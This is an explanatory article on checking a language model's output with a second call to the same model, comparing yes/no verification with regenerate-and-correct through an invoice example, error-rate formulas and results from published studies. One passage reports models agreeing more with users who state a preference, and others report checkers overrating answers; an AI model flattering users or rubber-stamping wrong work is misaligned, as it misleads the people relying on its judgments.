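# Checking a language model's output with the same model: regenerating and correcting compared with asking yes or no

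## What are the two checks, and how are their errors counted?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. People use these models to answer questions, write code and copy data out of documents, and some of the output is wrong. A common precaution is to call the model again to check the output of the first call, the *draft*. In both forms of this check, the prompt shows the model its draft. A *yes/no check* asks only whether the draft is correct, while *regenerate-and-correct* asks for a full new version with the errors fixed.

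The phrase "double validation" has no settled definition in research, and papers use the nearest term, "self-validation", in different ways. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) uses it for an algorithm that joins a question, the model's response and the words "correct? yes or no", sends the result back to the model several times, and accepts the response if more than 80% of the replies are yes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis* (2023), a paper on finding bugs in program code, uses it for a step in which the model reassesses and corrects its earlier responses. Here, double validation means any second call in which a model checks its own draft, but we name the two forms separately because their errors are counted differently.

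The two checks also require different abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits self-correction into detecting that an output contains an error, locating the error, and producing a corrected solution. A yes/no check requires only detection, while regenerate-and-correct requires a correct final answer. A model can sometimes reach that answer without noticing an error, by redoing the task more accurately.

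### One invoice, two prompts

Suppose a company uses a model to enter supplier invoices into its accounts. One invoice reads:

```
Harrow Print Ltd
Invoice no.          20418
Invoice date         3 March 2026
Payment due          2 April 2026
Subtotal             1,200.00
VAT 20%                240.00
Total                1,440.00
Deposit received      -200.00
Balance due          1,240.00
```

The company wants five fields, and the model returns this draft:

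```
supplier:        Harrow Print Ltd
invoice number:  20418
invoice date:    3 March 2026
due date:        2 April 2026
amount to pay:   1,440.00
```

Four fields are right, but the amount is wrong because the company has already paid a deposit and owes 1,240.00. The wrong figure appears on the invoice next to the word "Total", so a careless reader could easily accept it.

A yes/no check on this draft could use the following prompt:

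```
Here is an invoice, followed by a record of its contents.
(invoice text)
(draft record)
Is every field in the record correct? Answer yes or no.
```

The right reply is "no", which doesn't show which field is wrong. Some yes/no prompts also ask for reasoning. Those in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) tell the checker to explain its answer first and end with one of two fixed sentences, so that a program can still read the verdict.

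The regenerate-and-correct prompt differs only in its last lines:

```
Here is an invoice, followed by a record of its contents.
(invoice text)
(draft record)
Write the full record again from the invoice, with all five
fields. Correct any value that the invoice contradicts.
```

The last sentence of that prompt matters. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gave 11 models the same first answers with five revision instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to stay to strong encouragement to switch. The forceful instructions to switch spoiled more additional answers than they repaired. For arithmetic, Zhang also used a hybrid prompt that asked for a verdict and any repair in a single reply. The model had to output either KEEP and the old answer or CHANGE and a corrected one.

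In *blind regeneration*, the company runs its original extraction prompt a second time without showing the model the draft, then compares the two records field by field. If one record has 1,440.00 and the other 1,240.00, at least one is wrong, but you can't tell which from the comparison alone.

These checks differ from ordinary software validation. Aalto University's programming course *Building Applications with Large Language Models* teaches developers to verify that a model's response contains the fields the program expects. The draft above would pass such a test because it has all five fields and the amount is a number.

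### What happens inside the second call

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Picking at random according to these probabilities is called *sampling*, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token.

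Even then, two identical requests can return different text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. A different batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which slightly changes the rounding, and this can change which token the model picks. So a second extraction of the same invoice may differ from the first. Some newer models also restrict the temperature setting. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, an October 2026 model, can return an error.

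*Chain of thought* is written working that the model produces before its answer. According to Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023) in *SelfCheck*, prompts that elicit it let models answer questions by reasoning in steps. The working becomes part of the text so far, so it affects every token that follows. A *reasoning model* has learned in training to write a long chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one. Anthropic lists thinking as always on for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, so when asked a yes/no question, either model may write working that the user never sees before it gives a one-word verdict.

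That working may amount to a second attempt at the task. *S²R* (2025), which presents a method for teaching models to verify and correct themselves, reports that during the collection of training data, models tended to verify an answer by solving the problem, even when the prompt told them not to. The two checks therefore overlap in what the model does, but one reliably produces a verdict and the other a new record.

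The second call can also run in the *same conversation* as the first, where the model sees its own earlier turns, or in a *fresh context*, where it sees only the invoice and the record. This choice may matter. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) planted false claims in the text given to models. On mathematics problems, Qwen-72B adopted the false claim in 83.3% of cases when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and in at most 3.3% when it was labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a memory store. Each setting had only 30 cases, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

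Whole reviews show a much weaker effect. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and scored reviewers by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and single reviews in the same session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage, which came from the first of the runs. Fresh-session reviews did clearly beat a *second* review in the same session, which scored 21.7%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reuses these data, adds that the fresh-session comparison changes both the session and whether the reviewer can see the original request.

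Checks also differ in what information the model receives. In *intrinsic self-correction*, as Zhang defines it, a model revises its answer without receiving anything new from outside. Rereading the invoice counts as intrinsic because the model had the invoice the first time. The check becomes *externally informed* if the second call also receives, for example, the purchase order or the result of a small program that subtracts the deposit from the total. Telling the model only that its draft is wrong also counts as outside information. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) deliberately tells models which of their answers were wrong, to measure correction separately from detection.

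Much of the older disagreement about self-correction came from mixing these settings. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found that self-correction worked with reliable external feedback, but found no earlier work showing success on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model alone. Ryo Kamoi, one of the survey's authors, told *Communications of the ACM* in the article "Self-Correction in Large Language Models" that detecting the error is the bottleneck. Newer results are more favourable for some kinds of task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) measured gains without external feedback, most consistently on logic puzzles where a model can test an answer against explicit constraints.

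### Counting verdicts

A yes/no check errs when it accepts a wrong draft or rejects a correct one. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong drafts that it rejects, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong drafts that it accepts. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct drafts that it rejects. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports the catch rate as recall and one minus the false alarm rate as specificity.

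In an invented example, 80% of 1,000 invoice drafts are correct, and a check has a catch rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 2%. Real models vary widely.

| | Correct drafts | Wrong drafts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 784 | 140 | 924 |
| Check rejects | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| All | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 924 accepted drafts, 784 are correct, or about 85%. With A for the share of drafts that are correct, the general formula is:

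accuracy of accepted drafts = A × (1 − false alarm) / [A × (1 − false alarm) + (1 − A) × (1 − catch)]

If the catch rate equals the false alarm rate, the formula gives A again, because the check doesn't separate correct outputs from wrong ones. A checker that rejects 30% of all outputs at random catches about 30% of the errors, but it is useless because it also rejects about 30% of the correct outputs.

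The step from 80% to 85% comes from setting aside 76 records for someone to review, not from repairing any. The company's accounts improve only when that review happens. The share of rejected drafts that are wrong depends heavily on A. In the example, it is 60 of 76. If 95% of the drafts had been correct to begin with, the same check would have rejected 15 wrong drafts and 19 correct ones, so the reviewer would mostly be confirming correct records.

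### Counting rewrites

Regenerate-and-correct returns a new record, so each item has a state before and a state after. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, set out the four possible transitions. For the amount on the invoice they look like this:

| Before | After | Example |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1,240.00 stays 1,240.00 |
| right | wrong | 1,240.00 becomes 1,440.00 |
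| wrong | right | 1,440.00 becomes 1,240.00 |
| wrong | wrong | 1,440.00 stays, or becomes 1,200.00 |

The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong drafts that become correct, and the *harm rate* is the share of correct drafts that become wrong, so each has its own denominator. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, says the same yes-or-no rule for success must apply before and after the rewrite. The counts also depend on the unit chosen. If a rewrite fixes the amount on our invoice but garbles the invoice date, counting by field gives one recovery and one harm, while counting by whole record gives neither, because the record was wrong before and is still wrong.

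The literature has several names for each of these rates:

| Rate | Other names |
|---|---|
| Recovery | correction rate (Reitich); Critique Score (Yang and colleagues) |
| Harm | corruption rate (Reitich); one minus the Confidence Level (Yang and colleagues); one minus the retention rate (*Reflection or Re-Generation?*) |

The effect on accuracy follows directly. Before the rewrite, a share A of the drafts is correct and a share 1 − A is wrong. The rewrite turns (1 − A) × recovery of all items from wrong to right, and A × harm of all items from right to wrong. The other two transitions leave the total alone. Therefore:

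change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery − A × harm

Reitich stresses that this identity follows from counting alone and holds exactly for any set of items with both states recorded. Zhang uses it too, and Reitich notes that Liu and Meng derived it independently in 2026.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rewrite has a recovery rate of 30% and a harm rate of 5%. If 60% of the drafts are correct, it gains 0.40 × 30 = 12 points and loses 0.60 × 5 = 3, so accuracy rises by 9 points. If 95% are correct, it gains 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points and loses 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, and accuracy falls by 3.25. The model, the prompt and both rates are identical in the two cases. Setting the change to zero and solving for A gives the point where gains and losses cancel:

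break-even accuracy = recovery / (recovery + harm)

Here that is 30/35, or about 86%. Below it the rewrite helps on balance, and above it the rewrite does damage.

The higher the starting accuracy, the higher the recovery rate must be to offset a given harm rate. According to Reitich, breaking even requires a recovery rate A/(1 − A) times the harm rate, where A is the starting accuracy. This is 3 times at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. At 95% accuracy, a harm rate of 5% therefore requires a recovery rate of 95%, and no recovery rate is high enough if the harm rate exceeds 1/19, or about 5.3%.

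These results are not directly comparable with those for the yes/no check, because the percentages cover different sets of records. On the earlier 1,000 drafts, 80% of them correct, this rewrite would repair 60 and spoil 40, leaving 820 correct, or 82% of all the drafts. The yes/no check gave about 85%, but only among the 924 accepted records, with 76 still waiting. If a clerk then corrected every wrong record among the 76, the yes/no route would end with 860 correct, though it would also take the clerk's time. Reitich keeps verdict-only checks off the axes used for rewriting for a related reason, because those axes measure whether the answer is right, while a verdict-only check is measured by what the judge called the answer.

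The break-even point is also the limit that accuracy approaches when a system rewrites its output repeatedly, if recovery and harm stay the same in every round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this limit is recovery / (recovery + harm) from any starting point. With the rates above, the limit is 86%, and the distance to it shrinks by 35% per round. A set of drafts that begins at 60% accuracy rises to 69%, then 75%, and is near 83% after five rounds. A set that begins at 95% falls towards 86%.

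In five-round tests on eight older models, the measured curves closely followed the predicted ones. Constant rates are still a strong assumption, because the drafts still wrong after one rewrite are likely to be the harder ones, so recovery should drop in the next round. *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, which ran up to five passes under several strategies, found almost no new information after the first revision. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* found that models became worse at recognising the correct responses still in the loop, which would increase harm.

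### Reading published figures

Many studies report only accuracy before and after self-correction, which is not enough to determine the harm rate or the recovery rate. Reitich reworked a well-known result by Huang and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after one round of self-correction. The model may have changed eight correct answers to wrong ones and corrected none, or changed 17 and corrected all nine that were wrong, or anything in between. The harm rate is therefore between 4% and 9%, and the recovery rate is between 0% and 100%.

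Other studies do report the transitions, but as shares of all items, which can make the harm look small. Stav and colleagues, for example, report that Mistral Large went from right to wrong on 6% of a set of very hard multiple-choice questions. Only 9.5% of its first answers were right, so the harm rate as defined above is 63%.

A recovery rate should also be compared with the rate expected by chance. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* points out that on questions with four options, a model that drops its first answer and guesses among the other three will recover 33.3% of its errors. On true-or-false questions, a model that always switches has recovery and harm rates of 100%. A guess is much less likely to correct a wrong amount on an invoice.

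The wrong-to-wrong cell includes both repeated wrong answers and new ones. When *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, examined wrong answers that stayed wrong after self-correction, 56.1% were the same answer again and 28.1% were a different wrong answer. Both count as zero in the identity, but a changed answer is a sign of instability that a system can flag if it compares the two versions. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a study of speech transcripts, shows a corrector replacing one wrong drug name with another, which counts as neither repair nor damage.

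Recovery and harm depend on the call's prompt, inputs and mix of tasks, and can change a lot when one of these changes. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when the prompt also included helper material written by another model.

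## How often does a model say yes to its own wrong answer?

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, made an early case for asking a model about its own answers. They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, missing-word puzzles and programming. Each model answered a question and then saw its own answer again in a true-or-false format. For the invoice, the second prompt would look like this:

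```
Question: How much does the company still owe?
(invoice text)
Proposed Answer: 1,440.00
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The software reads the probability the model gives to "(A)", the label for "True", so the model doesn't need to write a verdict. This probability is called *P(True)*. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the same model's answers overall, and the gap was wider for larger models. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models were improving faster at judging answers than at producing them. If that held in general, a short yes/no check would be worth adding to almost any system.

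The result depended heavily on the prompt. Without examples from the task, P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers and matched the real success rate poorly. The better figures came from prompts with 20 solved examples. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped with short answers, but helped less with programs and worked mathematics.

Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when the answers were their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model is overconfident about them.

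### A good probability can still give a bad verdict

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the real frequencies, so that 70% of the answers to which it gives a P(True) of 0.7 are right. Its yes or no answers can still be unreliable. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to 800 drafts, of which 720 are right, and 0.6 to another 200, of which 120 are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but at temperature 0 it outputs the more likely label, which is "true" for all 1,000 drafts, including the 160 wrong ones, so its false acceptance rate is 100%.

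A system with access to the probabilities, which a one-word verdict leaves out, could set the cut-off at 0.7 instead. It would reject the 200 doubtful drafts, including 80 of the 160 wrong ones but also 120 of the 840 correct ones.

Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can tell correct drafts from wrong ones, either. A model that gave 0.84 to every draft in this example would be calibrated too, but its scores would be useless for finding errors. Researchers measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones with *AUROC*, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. In the 2022 tests, extra examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration, not AUROC.

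Most of those models were trained only to predict text, but people now mostly use models that were trained further as assistants. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested one of these assistants and found that its probabilities were badly off, although raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed them.

### Do models judge their answers better than they produce them?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this on 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. Each model answered the same question several times and then picked the one it judged best from its own answers. Jiang and colleagues compared the score of that pick with the score of an answer drawn at random from the same set. If models judge answers better than they produce them, the pick should score higher.

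Choosing an answer beat drawing one at random by a statistically significant margin in only 2 of 56 experiments, both on trivia. Choosing raised Llama 2 70B's score from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 67.1% to 69.2%. Llama 2 7B did much worse when choosing, scoring 20.2% compared with 37.1% for a random draw. Adding more examples or written reasoning to the prompt made little difference to the Llama 2 chat models.

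This is weaker evidence against yes/no checks than it looks, because choosing one answer from a set is a different task from accepting or rejecting a single draft. Choosing can help only when the set contains both right and wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo was already right on 93.6% of the school mathematics problems, so it had little room to gain. The strongest models did gain slightly on nearly every task.

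In a more informative follow-up experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers with cruder ones, for example by multiplying or dividing a wrong number by 100, and the models chose better. They could reject implausible answers but had trouble rejecting the mistakes they had actually made. This fits the 2022 finding that models judge a smaller model's answers more easily than their own.

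### Measured verdicts

In the benchmark from *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, GPT-4 judged its own responses on three tasks, with 140 responses per task. About 62% of the responses contained an error. The tasks were writing a mathematics problem to a specification, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a question rests on a false premise.

| Task | Own errors GPT-4 caught | Own errors GPT-4 accepted | Errors human experts caught |
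|---|---|---|---|
| Writing mathematics problems | 48.0% | 52.0% | 81.8% |
| Checking claims | 6.8% | 93.2% | 95.5% |
| Spotting false premises | 11.5% | 88.5% | 86.4% |

GPT-4 missed most of its errors even though the prompts asked for an explanation as well as a verdict. When it rejected a response, it was usually right, and it was always right on the claims task.

Llama 2 70B, which also judged its own responses, caught far more of its errors, 82.9% on the claims task. But 80.6% of all its responses were wrong, as were 82.4% of those it rejected, so rejecting responses at random would have been almost as accurate. Across all 12 checkers, most of which judged other models' responses, the stronger ones tended to make more accurate rejections but catch fewer errors. Error detection did not improve with five verdicts from one model, verdicts from several models, or added written evaluation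 steps.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured somewhat newer ones in *UQ*, while building checks for answers to unsolved questions. They needed known answers to score the checks, so they used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Five models supplied 100 answers each, so when one of them acted as the checker, only a fifth of the answers were its own.

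When simply asked whether each answer was correct, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict 21.6% of the time. The published figures imply that only 65 of the 500 answers were correct, and that Claude said yes to 59 of those (91%) and to 386 of the 435 wrong ones (89%). Its verdict therefore gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct.

Nie and colleagues then combined several checks. In their three-stage version, the model works out what question the answer would fit and compares it with the real one, looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct. It makes each judgment three times, and an answer must pass every time. This raised Claude's accuracy to 73.2%, but *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, rose only from 13% to 20%, and the check rejected 84% of the correct answers.

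Accuracy is a poor guide here because so few answers were right. A check that rejected everything would have scored 87% on the 500 answers, more than any method Nie and colleagues list. The table gives error rates worked out from their figures:

| Checker and method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain question | 89% | 9% | 13% |
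| o3-mini, plain question | 87% | 3% | 14% |
| o3, plain question | 45% | 22% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five detailed checks, all must pass | 65% | 18% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three stages | 14% | 84% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, three stages, both must pass | 6% | 75% | 40% |

The row for Claude's three-stage check is only roughly comparable, because its figures imply that about 18% of the answers were correct, not 13%. Changing the model from o3-mini to o3 nearly halved false acceptance on the plain question and moderately increased false alarms. Stacking checks cut false acceptance much further, but mostly by rejecting nearly every answer.

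The same problem affects the argument in *UQ* that judging is easier than answering. On the hard questions, o3 answered about 20% correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. These two numbers can't be compared directly, because when four out of five answers are wrong, a checker can reach 80% accuracy by always saying no. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the picked answer and the random answer the same way.

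Simple checks were also biased by which model had written the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own answers more than those of other models, OpenAI's models overrated one another's answers, and Claude overrated every model's answers. The three-stage check with o3 removed most of this bias. Nie and colleagues also applied the three-stage check to the unsolved questions. Reviewers examined accepted answers to 91 of these questions and confirmed correct answers to only 10. A common fault that the check had missed was a reference to a publication that does not exist.

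### Stopping at the obvious detail

Models may say yes to their own wrong answers partly because they check what is easiest to check. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave models scientific claims and evidence from clinical trials, tables or charts. In ordinary false claims, the error was in the most prominent detail, such as a flipped number. The researchers also built false claims in which the evidence supported the prominent detail but contradicted something less obvious, often a relationship between two pieces of evidence.

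The wrong amount on our invoice is this kind of error, because the checker can notice it only by connecting the total with the deposit further down.

All eight commercial models did worse on the less obvious errors. On charts, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 87.3% of the ordinary false claims but only 60.6% of the harder ones. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 92.5% to 87.7%. These models were judging claims from other sources rather than their own drafts, and they caught a far larger share of errors than models did in the self-checks above.

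Liu and colleagues then told Gemini 3 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it. The model caught more of the hard errors, but also rejected more true claims. Asking it to list the parts before judging them strengthened both effects. The instructions made the model stricter, but not much better at telling true claims from false ones.

In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, did judge its own answers. The questions were 200 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 200 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A rejection counted as valid only if the answer was wrong and the model identified the exact mistake. With a normal prompt, about 25% of its rejections were valid on each set. The instruction to check every part raised the share to 29.0% on AIME and 27.3% on GPQA, while a more permissive instruction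 lowered it.

The evidence that models stop early comes from their written reasoning about clinical trials, which tended to cover fewer parts of a false claim when the models accepted it. Liu and colleagues didn't analyse the AIME and GPQA reasoning in this way, so the idea that GPT-4o-mini also stopped early on its own answers is plausible but unproven.

### Is it just a habit of saying yes?

If models accepted wrong drafts because of a bias toward saying yes, better wording might solve the problem. Some studies of models as judges do find such a bias. *Judging the Judges* (2024), in which models marked other models' answers, estimated that when a judge isn't applying the marking criteria properly, GPT-4 calls the answer correct 69% of the time and Llama 2 70B does so 99% of the time. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students.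 They recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. That study tested models as judges in general, not as checkers of their own drafts.

On ordinary yes/no questions, models often lean the other way, toward "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, not about their own drafts. He first had them choose between two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and then posed the same choice as a yes/no question. In English, the answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. When he asked whether the model *disagreed*, which reversed the meaning of "no", four of the five models still answered "no" more often, apparently because of a bias toward the word itself. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

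Other question-answering studies add some detail, again without showing a model its own draft:

- *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "no" in every model it tested on yes/no questions, and less bias in larger models and those trained to follow instructions.
- *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the pull towards "no" strongest where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Supplying context or allowing "I don't know" reduced it, while asking for a chain of thought made it worse.
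- *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong leans in both directions, depending on the model.

A general bias towards "yes" therefore probably isn't the main reason models accept their own errors. A simpler explanation is that the model doesn't find the error, so it says yes. A bias towards either answer also tends to raise or lower the catch rate and the false alarm rate together, so removing it wouldn't by itself help a model tell right answers from wrong ones.

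Some newer models have a bias towards yes that rewording can't easily expose. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten models, using moral dilemmas rather than drafts. He independently varied the wording, the order of the options and their labels, and measured each bias on a scale from −1 to +1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a bias of −0.70, towards the word "no", and another of −0.21, towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no preference for either word, but had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever its label. The biases were largest when a model was close to undecided, which suggests that they would matter most when a model is unsure about the draft it is checking.

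The wording of the request and the order of the possible verdicts affect error detection. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* compared asking a model to detect errors in a response with asking it to evaluate whether the response was valid, using the same definition of an error. Averaged over 12 models, asking for errors raised the catch rate by 16.9 points. Listing "error" before "no error" raised it by 16.0 points with one wording and 27.2 with the other. These effects varied greatly between models and were very small for the strong ones, which most needed a higher catch rate. The averages also combine self-checks with checks of other models' responses.

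A model's opening "yes" or "no" is less reliable when the question is negative. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight recent models about moral stories in six languages. The opening word contradicted the rest of the model's sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't it wrong?" A program that asks "Isn't this record wrong?" and reads only the first word could often store the opposite of the model's judgment.

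Hinting at the expected answer can also affect whether a model agrees. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) put 20 personal decisions to 106 models. When the user stated a preference, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the models. Compared with a neutral question, ending the statement with "right?" made older models agree more but newer ones agree less in five of six model families. These tests didn't involve checking drafts, but a prompt that opens with "I think this record is correct" risks making the model agree even when the record is wrong.

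Asking a model to reason reduces some of these biases. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.5's combined pull from word and position moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest setting. Models don't always write any reasoning when asked, though. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote none in 99.1% of calls. Huang also replaced the yes/no format by having the model state its decision in its own words and a second model classify the statement. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the statements and never assigned opposite decisions.

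## How often does rewriting repair an answer, and how often does it spoil one?

Interest in rewriting grew after *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported gains from it on seven tasks. In this method, one model writes a draft, then writes feedback on it and rewrites it using that feedback, up to four times. With GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 points on average.

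The gains depended heavily on the task. When GPT-4 had to write text containing up to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15% to 45%. In dialogue writing, judges preferred its rewritten reply 74.6% of the time and its draft 25.4%, although a preference doesn't show that the draft contained an error. On school mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%.

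Madaan and colleagues blame poor error detection for the mathematics result. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its answers, but about 25% of all its answers were wrong, so the feedback must have missed at least three-quarters of the errors. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain exceeded 5 points.

### Without the answer key

Papers on other early methods reported large gains on reasoning questions. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that two of these methods checked each attempt against the answer key and stopped if it was right. The harm rate was therefore zero by design, because the model never had a chance to change a correct answer, and even random guessing would have raised the score.

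Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the key on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

| Model and task | Draft | With key | Without key, one round | Without key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
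| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 191 to 183 correct answers after one round, and Reitich later reworked these figures. GPT-3.5 fell much further on CommonSenseQA, losing 37.7 points, so it must have spoiled at least about half of its correct answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

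Huang and colleagues tried three differently worded review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, and accuracy fell after one round in every case. One prompt was simply "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." With it, GPT-4 Turbo's score on GSM8K fell by half a point, but Llama 2's score on CommonSenseQA fell from 64% to 24%.

Huang and colleagues also found an unfair comparison in the *Self-Refine* task that gives the model a list of concepts. The prompt for the draft didn't make clear that the text must include every concept, but the feedback step had the model identify missing ones. With these prompts, rewriting raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the drafts alone reached 81.8%, and rewriting lowered this to 75.1%. A company whose extraction prompt never mentions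 deposits should likewise fix that prompt before paying for a second call.

To be useful, rewriting should also beat other uses of the same number of calls. One alternative is a *majority vote*, which samples several independent answers and keeps the most frequent one. Huang and colleagues compared it with multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question and then revise their answers after reading one another's. A single answer scored 76.7% on GSM8K. With six answers, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%.

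The same paper also allows a rough comparison between voting and having a model rewrite its own draft. GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% when it used three calls to write a draft, give feedback on it and rewrite it. A slightly older version scored 82.5% with a vote among three answers.

### An audit of 29 open models

Those tests used models from 2023. Zhang later measured rewriting on 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and tracked right and wrong drafts separately. The tasks were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (deciding whether statements about correlation support a causal claim). Rewriting every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

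Zhang gives full counts for six cases. The break-even points below follow from those counts:

| Model and task | Correct drafts | Repaired | Spoiled | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.7% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 130 | 44 | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
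| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 | 40 | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 301 | 50 | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 213 | 49 | 26.5% | 3.4% | 88.6% | +7.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B started with 230 correct answers and 1,089 wrong ones. It repaired 381 of the wrong answers and spoiled 44 of the correct ones, almost one in five. The net gain was 337 answers out of 1,319, or 25.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B had the same recovery rate on BoolQ and a much lower harm rate, but it lost accuracy because the accuracy of its drafts was already above the break-even point.

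The 25.5-point gain calls for some caution, because a starting score of 17.4% is implausibly low for this model. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured 81.6% for the same model on a sample of GSM8K, nearly double what it reached in Zhang's audit after rewriting. The gap is similar for Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 40.9% in Zhang's audit and 91.1% in theirs. Zhang's setup probably gave some models too little room to work out their first answers, so the second call made up for a poor first one. If Llama's recovery and harm rates stayed the same with 81.6% of drafts correct, rewriting would lower its accuracy by about 9 points.

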